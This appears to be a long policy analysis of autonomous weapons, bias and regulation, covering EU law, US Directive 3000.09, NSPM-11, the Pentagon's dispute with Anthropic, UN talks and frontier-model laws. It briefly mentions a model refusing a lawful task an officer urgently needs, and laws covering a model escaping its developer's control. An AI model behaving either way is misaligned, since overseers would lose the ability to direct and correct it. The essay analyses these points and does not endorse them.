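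But elsewhere the resolution calls for immediate funding of anti-tank and anti-personnel drone units and more support for AI that lets drones operate autonomously. It also praises the technology used in Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, saying it let drones identify and engage military targets autonomously, although President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. If "in the loop" means that a person approves every attack, the Parliament is asking for a stricter rule than the ICRC, which would allow some autonomous attacks on tanks. The Parliament cannot consistently ask for that rule while presenting drones that choose their own targets as an example for European industry.

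### A sensible division or a gap

Supporters of the military exclusion can argue that the Act would be the wrong law for weapons even if the EU had the power to extend it. The Act aims to protect people's health and safety, while a weapon is supposed to endanger some people and spare others. Blanchard and colleagues argue that war needs its own model of risk because fighters and civilians are not entitled to the same protection. The bias duties in Article 10 would also leave many objections to autonomous weapons unaddressed, since a provider could comply with them and still sell a drone that kills the commuters in the ICRC's bus example.

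Critics can reply that the separation has left weapons with neither bias duties nor rules of their own, since the UN talks have produced no binding instrument. The Act also bans some civilian practices that resemble military targeting. It probably prohibits a European police force from predicting crimes by ranking a whole population on behaviour alone, but it does not stop an army from ranking people in a similar way to decide whom to bomb.

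The critics are right that there is a gap, but it is only partial. International humanitarian law still applies, and the EU has at least one rule specifically about lethal autonomous weapons. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, denies funding to those that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control over target selection and attack. This condition does not mention bias. It covers only the fund's spending, so a member state may still develop such a weapon with its own money.

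Military systems are not subject to a specific duty to examine training data, record the results and warn operators about automation bias. Member states could create one without waiting for a treaty by having their defence ministries write requirements similar to Articles 10 and 14 into contracts. This would improve the weapons, but states would still have to decide whether their armies should buy them.

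### Risk thresholds for autonomous weapons

Blanchard and colleagues propose a system of risk levels designed for war. They adapt a framework from the UN's climate science panel and assess a weapon's risk by four factors: the hazard itself, such as unreliable target recognition or a large explosive charge; who and what is exposed to it; how vulnerable they are; and what safeguards exist, such as a limit on where the weapon can go. Bias could enter through poor target recognition. They also treat disability, poverty and discrimination as sources of vulnerability, so their method can count unequal harm even if the software's error rate is the same for every group.

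Regulators would then combine the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. In an illustrative table, Blanchard and colleagues rate a serious harm as negligible if its likelihood is below 20%, high between 20% and 60%, and extreme above that. They also adjust for the strength of the evidence, so an estimate below 20% that rests on weak evidence could count the same as a well-supported estimate of 20 to 40%. This adjustment would matter a great deal for bias in weapons, because armies have published almost no error rates.

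Blanchard and colleagues accept that the numbers need more work. In the earlier targeting example, the best weapon had a false positive rate of 0.01% among 20,000 civilians. Each civilian's risk is tiny, so the table would rate the risk of serious harm to that person as negligible. But if the errors are independent, the chance of striking at least one civilian is about 86%, which the table would rate as extreme. A regulator would have to decide whether "likelihood" refers to a person, a strike or a whole operation before the table could be useful for assessing a weapon.

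A risk rating also does not determine how much risk is acceptable. For that, Blanchard and colleagues turn to a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

Weight of the objection = (*I* × *W*₁) / (*C* × *W*₂)

Here *I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and *C* is how important the military purpose is in the particular case. *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the general importance of the principle and the purpose, respectively. A higher result means less tolerance of the weapon. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign values because states have not agreed on any and the choice could look arbitrary.

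The result depends heavily on who supplies the values. Suppose *W*₁ and *W*₂ are equal, and a drone scores 4 for its interference with distinction. A country facing invasion might also score the drone's military purpose 4, for a result of 1, while a country at peace might score it 1, for a result of 4. They would reach different conclusions about the same drone and the same danger to civilians without disagreeing about any fact. Someone who believes that no machine should ever decide to kill would reject the calculation, because no military benefit could outweigh that objection.

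Blanchard and colleagues would base the limits on the international community's risk tolerance, as agreed in a legitimate forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. They acknowledge that such a community is much harder to define for the world than for one country. The CCW is the obvious forum, but only governments can make decisions there, and only by consensus. Any limit could therefore be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant government would accept, and that government might expect to use the weapons mainly in other countries, whose civilians would bear the risk.

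## United States weapons policy and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The EU leaves weapons policy to its member states, but the United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The policy allows these weapons if they pass realistic tests and, in most cases, a review by senior officials. It also calls for developers to minimise bias in any AI in them. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic sought stricter limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

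### Human judgement and senior review

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the latest published version of the policy. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system is close to the GGE's. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a drone sent to find any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous.

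The directive's central rule requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. It does not define "appropriate", which Human Rights Watch (2023) called a missed opportunity because the 2012 version was just as vague. The phrase cannot mean that a person must approve every attack, because the directive permits weapons that select their own targets. A commander may therefore exercise judgment earlier, when deciding whether and where to launch the weapon and how long it will operate.

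Other rules make the phrase more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator. For example, if a commander sends drones to search a ridge for 30 minutes and the wind carries one towards a village, that drone must break off or request instructions. If jamming has cut its link, it can only break off. Operators must also be able to see what the system is doing and know how to switch its functions on and off.

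Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and of three again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research and engineering joins them for the earlier review, and the head of acquisition for the later one. Applied to systems like those in earlier examples, the rules work roughly as follows:

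| System | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| A drone steers itself onto a tank that its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review |
| A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises it | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
| A drone searches for enemy tanks and attacks them | Senior review |
| A drone searches for enemy soldiers and attacks them | Senior review |
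| Software such as Lavender recommends people to officers as targets | Probably outside the directive |

The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those aimed at equipment, mostly supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The United States thus distinguishes between targeting people and targeting objects, as the ICRC does. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, while the Pentagon requires three officials to review them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent. A provision of the defence authorisation act for 2026, summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and explain the reasons.

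It is hard to tell how strict the reviewers are. According to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or law enforcement and border control.

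The last row of the table may show the most important gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If officers approve its recommendations as hastily as they reportedly approved Lavender's, it makes little sense to review the drone that carries out the strike but not the program that chose the victim.

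### What testing must show

Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. For a drone that recognises tanks, this would mean testing it against decoys, camouflage and jamming as well as clear photographs. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. If the software later changes, testers must run further tests to check that the changes have not weakened its safety features.

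A weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, mission or intended surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer fits. The rule addresses one common source of bias, since an army could not use a weapon approved for open desert in a crowded city without another review.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Minimising failures means reducing such engagements to acceptable levels while achieving the mission. The directive expressly rejects the lowest possible risk as the goal, since a weapon could reach it by never firing. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves the reviewers to decide what is acceptable.

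Reviewers could reject the biased weapon in the earlier targeting example because 500 wrongful strikes are too many. But the testing rules do not require separate results for groups A and B, so the reviewers might never learn that civilians in group B faced four times the risk.

### The 2020 principle on bias

The directive addresses bias through five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "equitable", the department promises to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The directive reprints all five principles and requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with them. Reviewers must check that plans exist to meet this requirement before development begins, and that the weapon's use of AI is consistent with the principles before it enters service.

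An American weapon could therefore fail its review because of bias. But the principle is only one sentence long, and like the UN clause it names no groups and no measure of fairness. The "traceable" principle may do more in practice, because it requires data sources and methods that others can audit, and nobody could find the bias without them. States dropped traceability from the UN group's final report in September, although American policy already requires it for American weapons.

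The principles still appear to apply, since the 2023 directive incorporates them and the department has not publicly withdrawn either. It is less certain that developers follow them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. Officials told the office that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included systems for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage, and skewed training data could cause errors in both tasks.

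Some members of Congress seem to expect the department to weaken the principles. A Senate bill, S. 4697, defines them "as in effect on January 1, 2025", just before President Trump returned to office. If the bill became law, it would still refer to that version even if the department rewrote the principles.

### Memorandum 11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it replaced a Biden administration memorandum that centred on civil rights and privacy. The framework issued with Biden's memorandum had told agencies to look for harmful bias in high-impact systems. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from governance first to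 speed first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

The administration argues that earlier rules slowed the armed forces while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum still requires testing, and it holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It also presents AI as a way to carry out precise operations that harm fewer civilians, much as Arkin and Heller do.

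NSPM-11 mentions bias once, in a ban on using AI to "embed ideological bias". It doesn't define the term, but an obvious example would be a chatbot that slants its answers towards one political party. The ban would not naturally cover a sensor that mistakes the civilians of one ethnic group for fighters, because that error isn't ideological. If an engineer collected extra training images of that group to reduce algorithmic bias, an official might even see the work as political.

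The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. By early December no new version had become public, so the 2023 text was still the latest available to outsiders. The department may have changed its practice without announcing it, since NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex.

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again. Lau and colleagues report that the new version was to include requirements for human judgement before lethal force. NSPM-11 does not mention human judgement. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but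 a drone could obey its commander and still choose every target by itself.

Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use far more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that its mission includes building unmanned systems quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. Three busy department officials may be able to review a few weapons a year, but if developers submit dozens, the officials will have to spend less time on each or grant more waivers.

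### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to use models free of supplier policies that restrict lawful military uses. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

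On 27 February, after Anthropic rejected a final demand to accept all lawful uses, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from certain contracts. Congress wrote the relevant laws mainly to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The department designated Anthropic under two of these laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

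In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

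The California case was about the government's motive for punishing Anthropic and the appeal was about the danger of relying on the company, so neither court had to decide whether Claude should control a weapon. Anthropic could win the rehearing and still have no right to make the Pentagon accept its terms.

Lau and colleagues note that the National Security Agency reportedly kept access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model under a limited waiver, so the government has not treated the company as too dangerous to use at all. The waiver does not disprove the security argument, since an agency may accept a risk for a tool it badly needs, but it makes it harder to defend a general claim that Anthropic's models are unsafe for national security work.

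### The grounds each side gave

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in a public statement on 26 February. On weapons, he argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He called partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital. He accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary for defence, and offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable. On surveillance, he warned that AI could assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law did not yet address this.

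The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes and said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. In court, the government also raised a security concern, arguing that a supplier that can influence how a model behaves might interfere with it when soldiers depend on it.

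Algorithmic bias was not a main issue for either side. Officials objected to ideology in AI, and Trump called Anthropic "woke", but these complaints were about the company's politics, not about whether a weapon's errors would affect some groups more than others. Even if Claude's error rates had been equal across ethnic groups, Amodei would still have considered it too unreliable, and the Pentagon would still have refused to let a supplier restrict its use.

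Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is closer to a complaint about bias than to the dignity argument. Both are about errors and call for better engineering. If a future model became reliable enough and the safeguards existed, his stated reasons for objecting would no longer apply, but someone who objects on grounds of dignity would still think no machine should decide to kill. Reliability tests could also uncover bias if testers broke down the results by group.

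Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons also did not cover decision-support systems, and neither do the ICRC's proposed ban or the Pentagon's own directive. The limit would not have kept Claude out of Maven, the decision-support system that suggested targets in the strikes on Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic and published part of the contract. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but permits weapons that select their own targets. The clause might therefore forbid very little for a weapon that had passed the directive's senior review, even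 though it sounds close to what Anthropic wanted.

Two other terms may matter more. OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so loosening the directive later would not loosen the contract. The company also agreed to provide its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. A drone whose link is jammed could not use a model in a distant data centre, and that is when armies most want autonomy. The model could still choose targets for drones that stay connected.

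The Information reported in April that Google's agreement allows use for any lawful government purpose. The agreement states that the system is not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no power to veto lawful operations. xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses without seeking comparable limits. None of these reported terms sets a standard for bias.

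In practice, the companies differ mainly in who decides whether a use is allowed. Anthropic wanted limits that applied even to uses the government considered lawful. OpenAI's limit depends on what law and policy require, and Google's depends on what oversight the government considers appropriate. Because the Pentagon writes its own weapons policy, a promise to follow that policy restrains it only while the policy stays strict, unless the contract specifies which version applies, as OpenAI says its contract does.

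NSPM-11 has since made it riskier for a company to ask for more. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording is a little narrower, since a written condition doesn't give a company the technical ability to shut down a system. But a company that went to court to enforce its condition would be trying to prevent the system's use, so the firm's advice to its clients is prudent.

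### Whether suppliers or governments should set the limits

A supplier often knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Aircraft makers state a maximum load, and nobody accuses them of overstepping the air force's authority. Amodei's claim that language models are too unreliable to select targets is a similar warning. A private company is also normally free to refuse work it considers wrong.

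Supplier limits are also attractive while few laws govern autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, which it can revise or waive. If no statute prevents the military from releasing an unreliable weapon, a contract may be one of the few outside checks.

The case for leaving the decision to elected governments is still strong, partly because voters can remove a president but not a company's board. People who admire Anthropic's limits might object if a supplier refused to let its software defend an ally because the supplier did business with the attacker. An army would also struggle to fight with software from five companies if each defined autonomous weapons differently. And supplier limits may achieve little if a rival will accept the work, as OpenAI's quick agreement suggests.

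A company that states its conditions before signing leaves the government free to refuse them and buy elsewhere, with no harm to anyone in the field. But a government has good reason to forbid a company from switching off a model during a battle, since that could endanger soldiers and civilians. Anthropic denied in court that it could disable or alter Claude once the military was running it. That answers only part of the concern, because a company also shapes a model's behaviour through training, and the model might refuse a lawful task that an officer urgently needs done.

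A government worried about this could test the model beforehand, keep a second supplier or end the contract. Designating the company a security risk is much harsher, and if officials can do so whenever a supplier asks for conditions, they will hear fewer honest warnings about unreliable products. Neither a company nor the Pentagon should have the final word on rules this important. Congress is also elected and, unlike a supplier, can bind every branch of the armed forces. Lau and colleagues report that two former national security officials made a similar recommendation for the Council on Foreign Relations, urging Congress to put the revised weapons rules and a ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the next defence and intelligence acts.

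### Bills in Congress

Democrats introduced several bills on military AI in the weeks around Trump's memorandum. The most important came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed on 8 June. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of it in its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, along with parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping people in authority over lethal force. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced bills of their own.

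The committee's text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would write into law the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review process. It would also expand the standard by requiring that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

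These records could do more to address bias than the one-sentence principle of 2020, since the US military says it cannot tell which of its strikes relied on machine learning. Under the committee's text, investigators could at least see why a weapon had selected someone. To detect bias, they would still need to know who the victims were, and the Arms Control Association's account of the text mentions no requirement to measure whether errors affect some groups more than others.

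The text assigns the testing to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. If Congress strengthened the testing requirement and also accepted the cut, the office would have to judge more complicated weapons with far fewer resources.

Under the committee's text, an autonomous weapon that targets people could still pass review and enter service. The text urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it prohibits AI outright only in decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Gillibrand's bill would also forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets. The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals, so it would give Anthropic only part of what the company had asked for.

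The House passed its version of the defence act on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. Its announcement did not mention autonomous weapons, so it does not show whether the committee's limits on them remained in the text.

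## Rules for the AI systems used to design weapons

The American rules apply mainly to weapons and to the AI that armed forces use. Far fewer rules cover the AI that engineers can use while designing a weapon, for example to write code or analyse test results.

Suppose a company wants to build a drone that searches for soldiers and attacks them. A law on the weapon could forbid an army to use it. A law on development could forbid the company to build it, or require the government to examine it before production. A law on general-purpose AI would instead apply to the provider of a chatbot that the company's engineers consult. That provider may never learn that the drone exists, and most of its customers have nothing to do with weapons.

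A fairness audit would do little to help a provider find out whether its model helps people design weapons. Suppose 1,000 engineers in each of two countries ask a model for help designing a lethal autonomous drone, and it gives useful help to 900 in each. An audit comparing the two groups would show equal treatment, even though the model had helped 1,800 people design a weapon. The audit would show the same result if the model had refused all 2,000.

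Bias can still pass from a design tool into a weapon. If engineers use a model to generate images of civilians for training a weapon, and few of the images show one ethnic group, the weapon may recognise civilians from that group poorly. An audit of how the model treats its users would miss this, because the people in danger are not users.

### Legal review under Article 36

When a state that has joined Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions. For example, a gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles may be lawful on the open sea but unlawful beside an airport. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result or let anyone else check it.

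Russia and France have joined the protocol. India, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States have not, though the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews.

Legal reviewers examine the weapon, not the tools engineers used to make it. If a chatbot wrote part of the targeting software, they have to judge the finished software as they would if a person had written all of it. That is sensible, because whether an attack is lawful depends on what the weapon does. But only states have a duty to review weapons. The company that supplied the chatbot has no part in the review, and an armed group that used the same chatbot would not hold one.

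AI tools may also make legal reviews go out of date sooner. If engineers can rewrite targeting software in days instead of months, an approved weapon may soon differ from the version lawyers reviewed. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asked states to review any change with a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its expected effects.

Delegations disagreed about this clause on the morning of 2 September 2026 (United Nations transcript). Pakistan said that reviewing modifications mattered more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier weapon. Russia wanted to delete the clause because it considered such reviews part of any legal review. The United States proposed either deleting the clause or limiting it to changes that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially alter when an army may lawfully use it. The United Arab Emirates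 wanted to keep a threshold so that minor changes would not automatically trigger a review.

New Zealand pointed out that, under any such threshold, a state may need a review to find out whether a change has a substantial impact. The American wording usefully directs reviewers to the legal question but has the same problem. Armies could deal with it by briefly checking every change to the targeting software and holding a full review only where the check raised a doubt.

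States also disagreed about the duty itself. Turkey objected to wording copied from a treaty it had not joined, and preferred "should" to "must". The United States also opposed "must". India accepted "must" if the text made clear that each state had only its existing obligations. Legal reviews were still in the text on the last evening of the talks. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that evening that each state would conduct them in accordance with its own obligations.

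### Manufacture and design in the UN text

The December draft also contained two clauses on making these weapons. One banned making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The other required states to take the draft's rules into account in the "design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons.

The clause on manufacture originally let states keep a few prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. Reaching Critical Will reports that some participants called this a loophole. One complained that the drafters had copied the exception from the treaty on cluster munitions but left out that treaty's requirements to report what a state keeps. By September the drafters had removed the exception, and several governments then objected that the ban was too absolute.

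France, one of them, proposed keeping the ban for weapons "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL", but wanted further technical talks so that the rule would not hamper research or stop states from building a system to test defences against it. India argued that humanitarian law generally restricts the use of weapons, not their production. It was willing to work on the clause, preferably with the old exception restored. Turkey asked to delete the clause because it would affect defence planning, procurement and industrial policy. In its view, bans on production belong in treaties on particular weapons, such as the chemical weapons treaty.

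Russia also wanted the clause deleted. Its delegate called it "nonsense" to include the clause alongside the paragraph on legal reviews, arguing that a state that reviews its weapons properly will never build an unlawful one. Norway replied that the two paragraphs work together, because the review establishes that a weapon is unlawful and the ban on manufacture then forbids building it. Norway had the better argument. Russia's argument also depends on every state conducting reviews, and Turkey pointed out at the same meeting that it had never accepted Article 36.

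The ICRC (2026) had supported the ban, but the chair removed it on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.

The clause on design and development was weaker from the start, and by September its "must" had become "should". Russia and the United States wanted to delete it. The Russian delegate found it redundant, while the American delegate said it was unclear what states had to do and that "should" diluted the binding rules elsewhere in the text. Turkey could accept the clause if it kept "should", but objected to a vague reference to "other possible measures". Brazil defended the clause, saying that design is the most critical phase for ensuring that a weapon will later comply. According to the United Nations transcript of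 3 September, Pakistan added that if the clause was merely redundant, keeping it would do very little harm.

Russia accepted some mentions of design. It repeatedly asked the group to restore a passage from its 2019 report that requires states, during design, development, testing and deployment, to consider risks such as civilian casualties, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists. South Korea suggested replacing the disputed clause with this passage. This would have been an improvement, because the passage lists the risks, whereas the clause only referred back to the rest of the text.

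The final report does not mention design or development, according to Human Rights Watch. India had argued that states could do without the ban on manufacture partly because the design clause covered much of the same concern, but states ended up with neither the ban nor the clause.

The loss had a limited effect on AI used in design. The ban began only at manufacture, and Norway said the drafters had chosen that word so that states could still design and develop systems for testing countermeasures. The design clause was addressed to governments and would have created no duties for software companies, but it could have given a government a reason to ask its arms makers which AI tools they used and how they checked the results.

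One observer group, which appears in the automatic transcript as IHLYI, told delegates that technology companies, software developers, data providers and research institutions increasingly contribute to these weapons. It asked states to consider how to ensure due diligence, risk assessment, transparency and oversight of these suppliers, but did not propose new obligations for companies. Turkey, by contrast, used its closing statement to record its understanding that nothing in the report affects legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or requires anyone to share source code or training data. If other governments take the same view, outsiders will find it hard to check a supplier's data for bias or other problems.

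The subject may come back in the talks planned for 2027 and 2028, as Germany wants, but strict rules on development are unlikely. The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) says Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons.

### What AI companies forbid

No international rule covers AI design tools, so the most direct limits come from the companies that sell them. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 forbids customers from producing, modifying or designing weapons and other systems meant to harm people. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids developing, buying or using weapons, and explicitly includes conventional ones. If enforced, either policy would stop an engineer from using the company's chatbot to design an armed autonomous drone.

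Google's position has changed the most. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on military drone footage, Google promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Its generative AI use policy, last revised in December 2024, bans facilitating violent extremism and illegal activity, but neither ban would naturally apply to a licensed arms company.

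The stricter policies have exceptions. Anthropic can adapt its rules for selected government customers. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and that December it announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. It is therefore hard to tell from a public usage policy what a company has agreed with a particular customer. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable, so it was stricter about their use than about their development.

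Companies can enforce these policies on their own servers, where they can screen requests and close accounts. Screening is difficult because weapons engineers and civilians often ask for the same things. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for help with software that finds people in aerial images, and ten of them are designing a weapon. A filter that catches nine of those ten but wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else would also refuse about 1,000 rescue workers, farmers and students.

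A fairness audit can show whether the filter wrongly blocks some groups more often than others. If it blocked 3% of innocent users who wrote in Arabic and 0.5% of those who wrote in English, the error rate for Arabic would be six times as high. The provider should correct that, but equal rates of wrongful blocking would not make the filter better at detecting weapons engineers.

AI providers may find it more effective to check who their customers are than to screen individual questions. A provider could ask a business that wants large amounts of engineering help to identify itself and its products, much as a bank asks a new company where its money comes from. Students with occasional questions would not be affected. A determined arms maker could still open accounts through a subsidiary, but it would have to lie, which would give the provider clear grounds to close them.

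Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run the model privately, and the developer can neither see the requests nor stop them. In November 2024 Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that researchers, some of them from Chinese army institutes, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a military question-answering tool. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company replied that the army was not authorised to use its models, but it had no practical way to withdraw a model that people had already downloaded.

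### Frontier-model laws and their definitions of severe risk

Several governments now regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. Whether these rules apply to the design of autonomous weapons depends on which risks they name.

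SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Acting without meaningful human oversight, it might carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user.

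Suppose engineers design a swarm of armed drones with a model's help, and the swarm kills 60 people in a market. The death toll meets the law's threshold, but the drones are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The law's clause on murder covers what the model itself does, not what it helps people build, and the drones' onboard software would probably be a small recognition program rather than a frontier model. The law would clearly apply if the model had instead helped the engineers make a nerve agent that killed 60 people.

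SB 53's clause on murder might apply if a frontier model itself chose the victims. It would not apply to an attack that the law of war permits, since a soldier who lawfully kills an enemy fighter does not commit murder. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and that exclusion would cover most American military uses.

New York's law names the same four kinds of weapon as California's and has a similar clause on crimes that a model commits by itself. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas California allows 15 days.

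The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader. It covers any large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models, which could include harm from conventional weapons. The official code of practice of July 2025, which providers may follow to show that they comply, requires them to assess four specific risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

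| Rules | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help with designing conventional autonomous weapons | A model that itself kills people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Named | Not named | Covered if it would be murder and exceeds the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Named | Not named | Covered on similar terms |
| EU code of practice | Named | Not named, but a provider may identify it as a further risk | Covered if people lose control of the model |

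The AI Act's preamble includes harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose models, but it mentions weapons design only in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore gives providers more reason to test a model for discrimination than to test how much it could help someone build an autonomous drone. The Act's military exclusion does not explain this difference, because a model sold to the general public is not exclusively military, so its provider must obey the Act even if some customers make weapons.

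The 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, but not for conventional weapons. A company may therefore forbid designing conventional weapons in its usage policy without testing how well its model can design them.

Concentrating on unconventional weapons is reasonable. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, so almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask for help making one. A handful of people could also kill thousands with them. Making conventional weapons is a legal industry that many governments consider essential. A law that treated all help with conventional weapons as a catastrophic risk would cover body armour tests and the drones Ukraine uses to defend itself.

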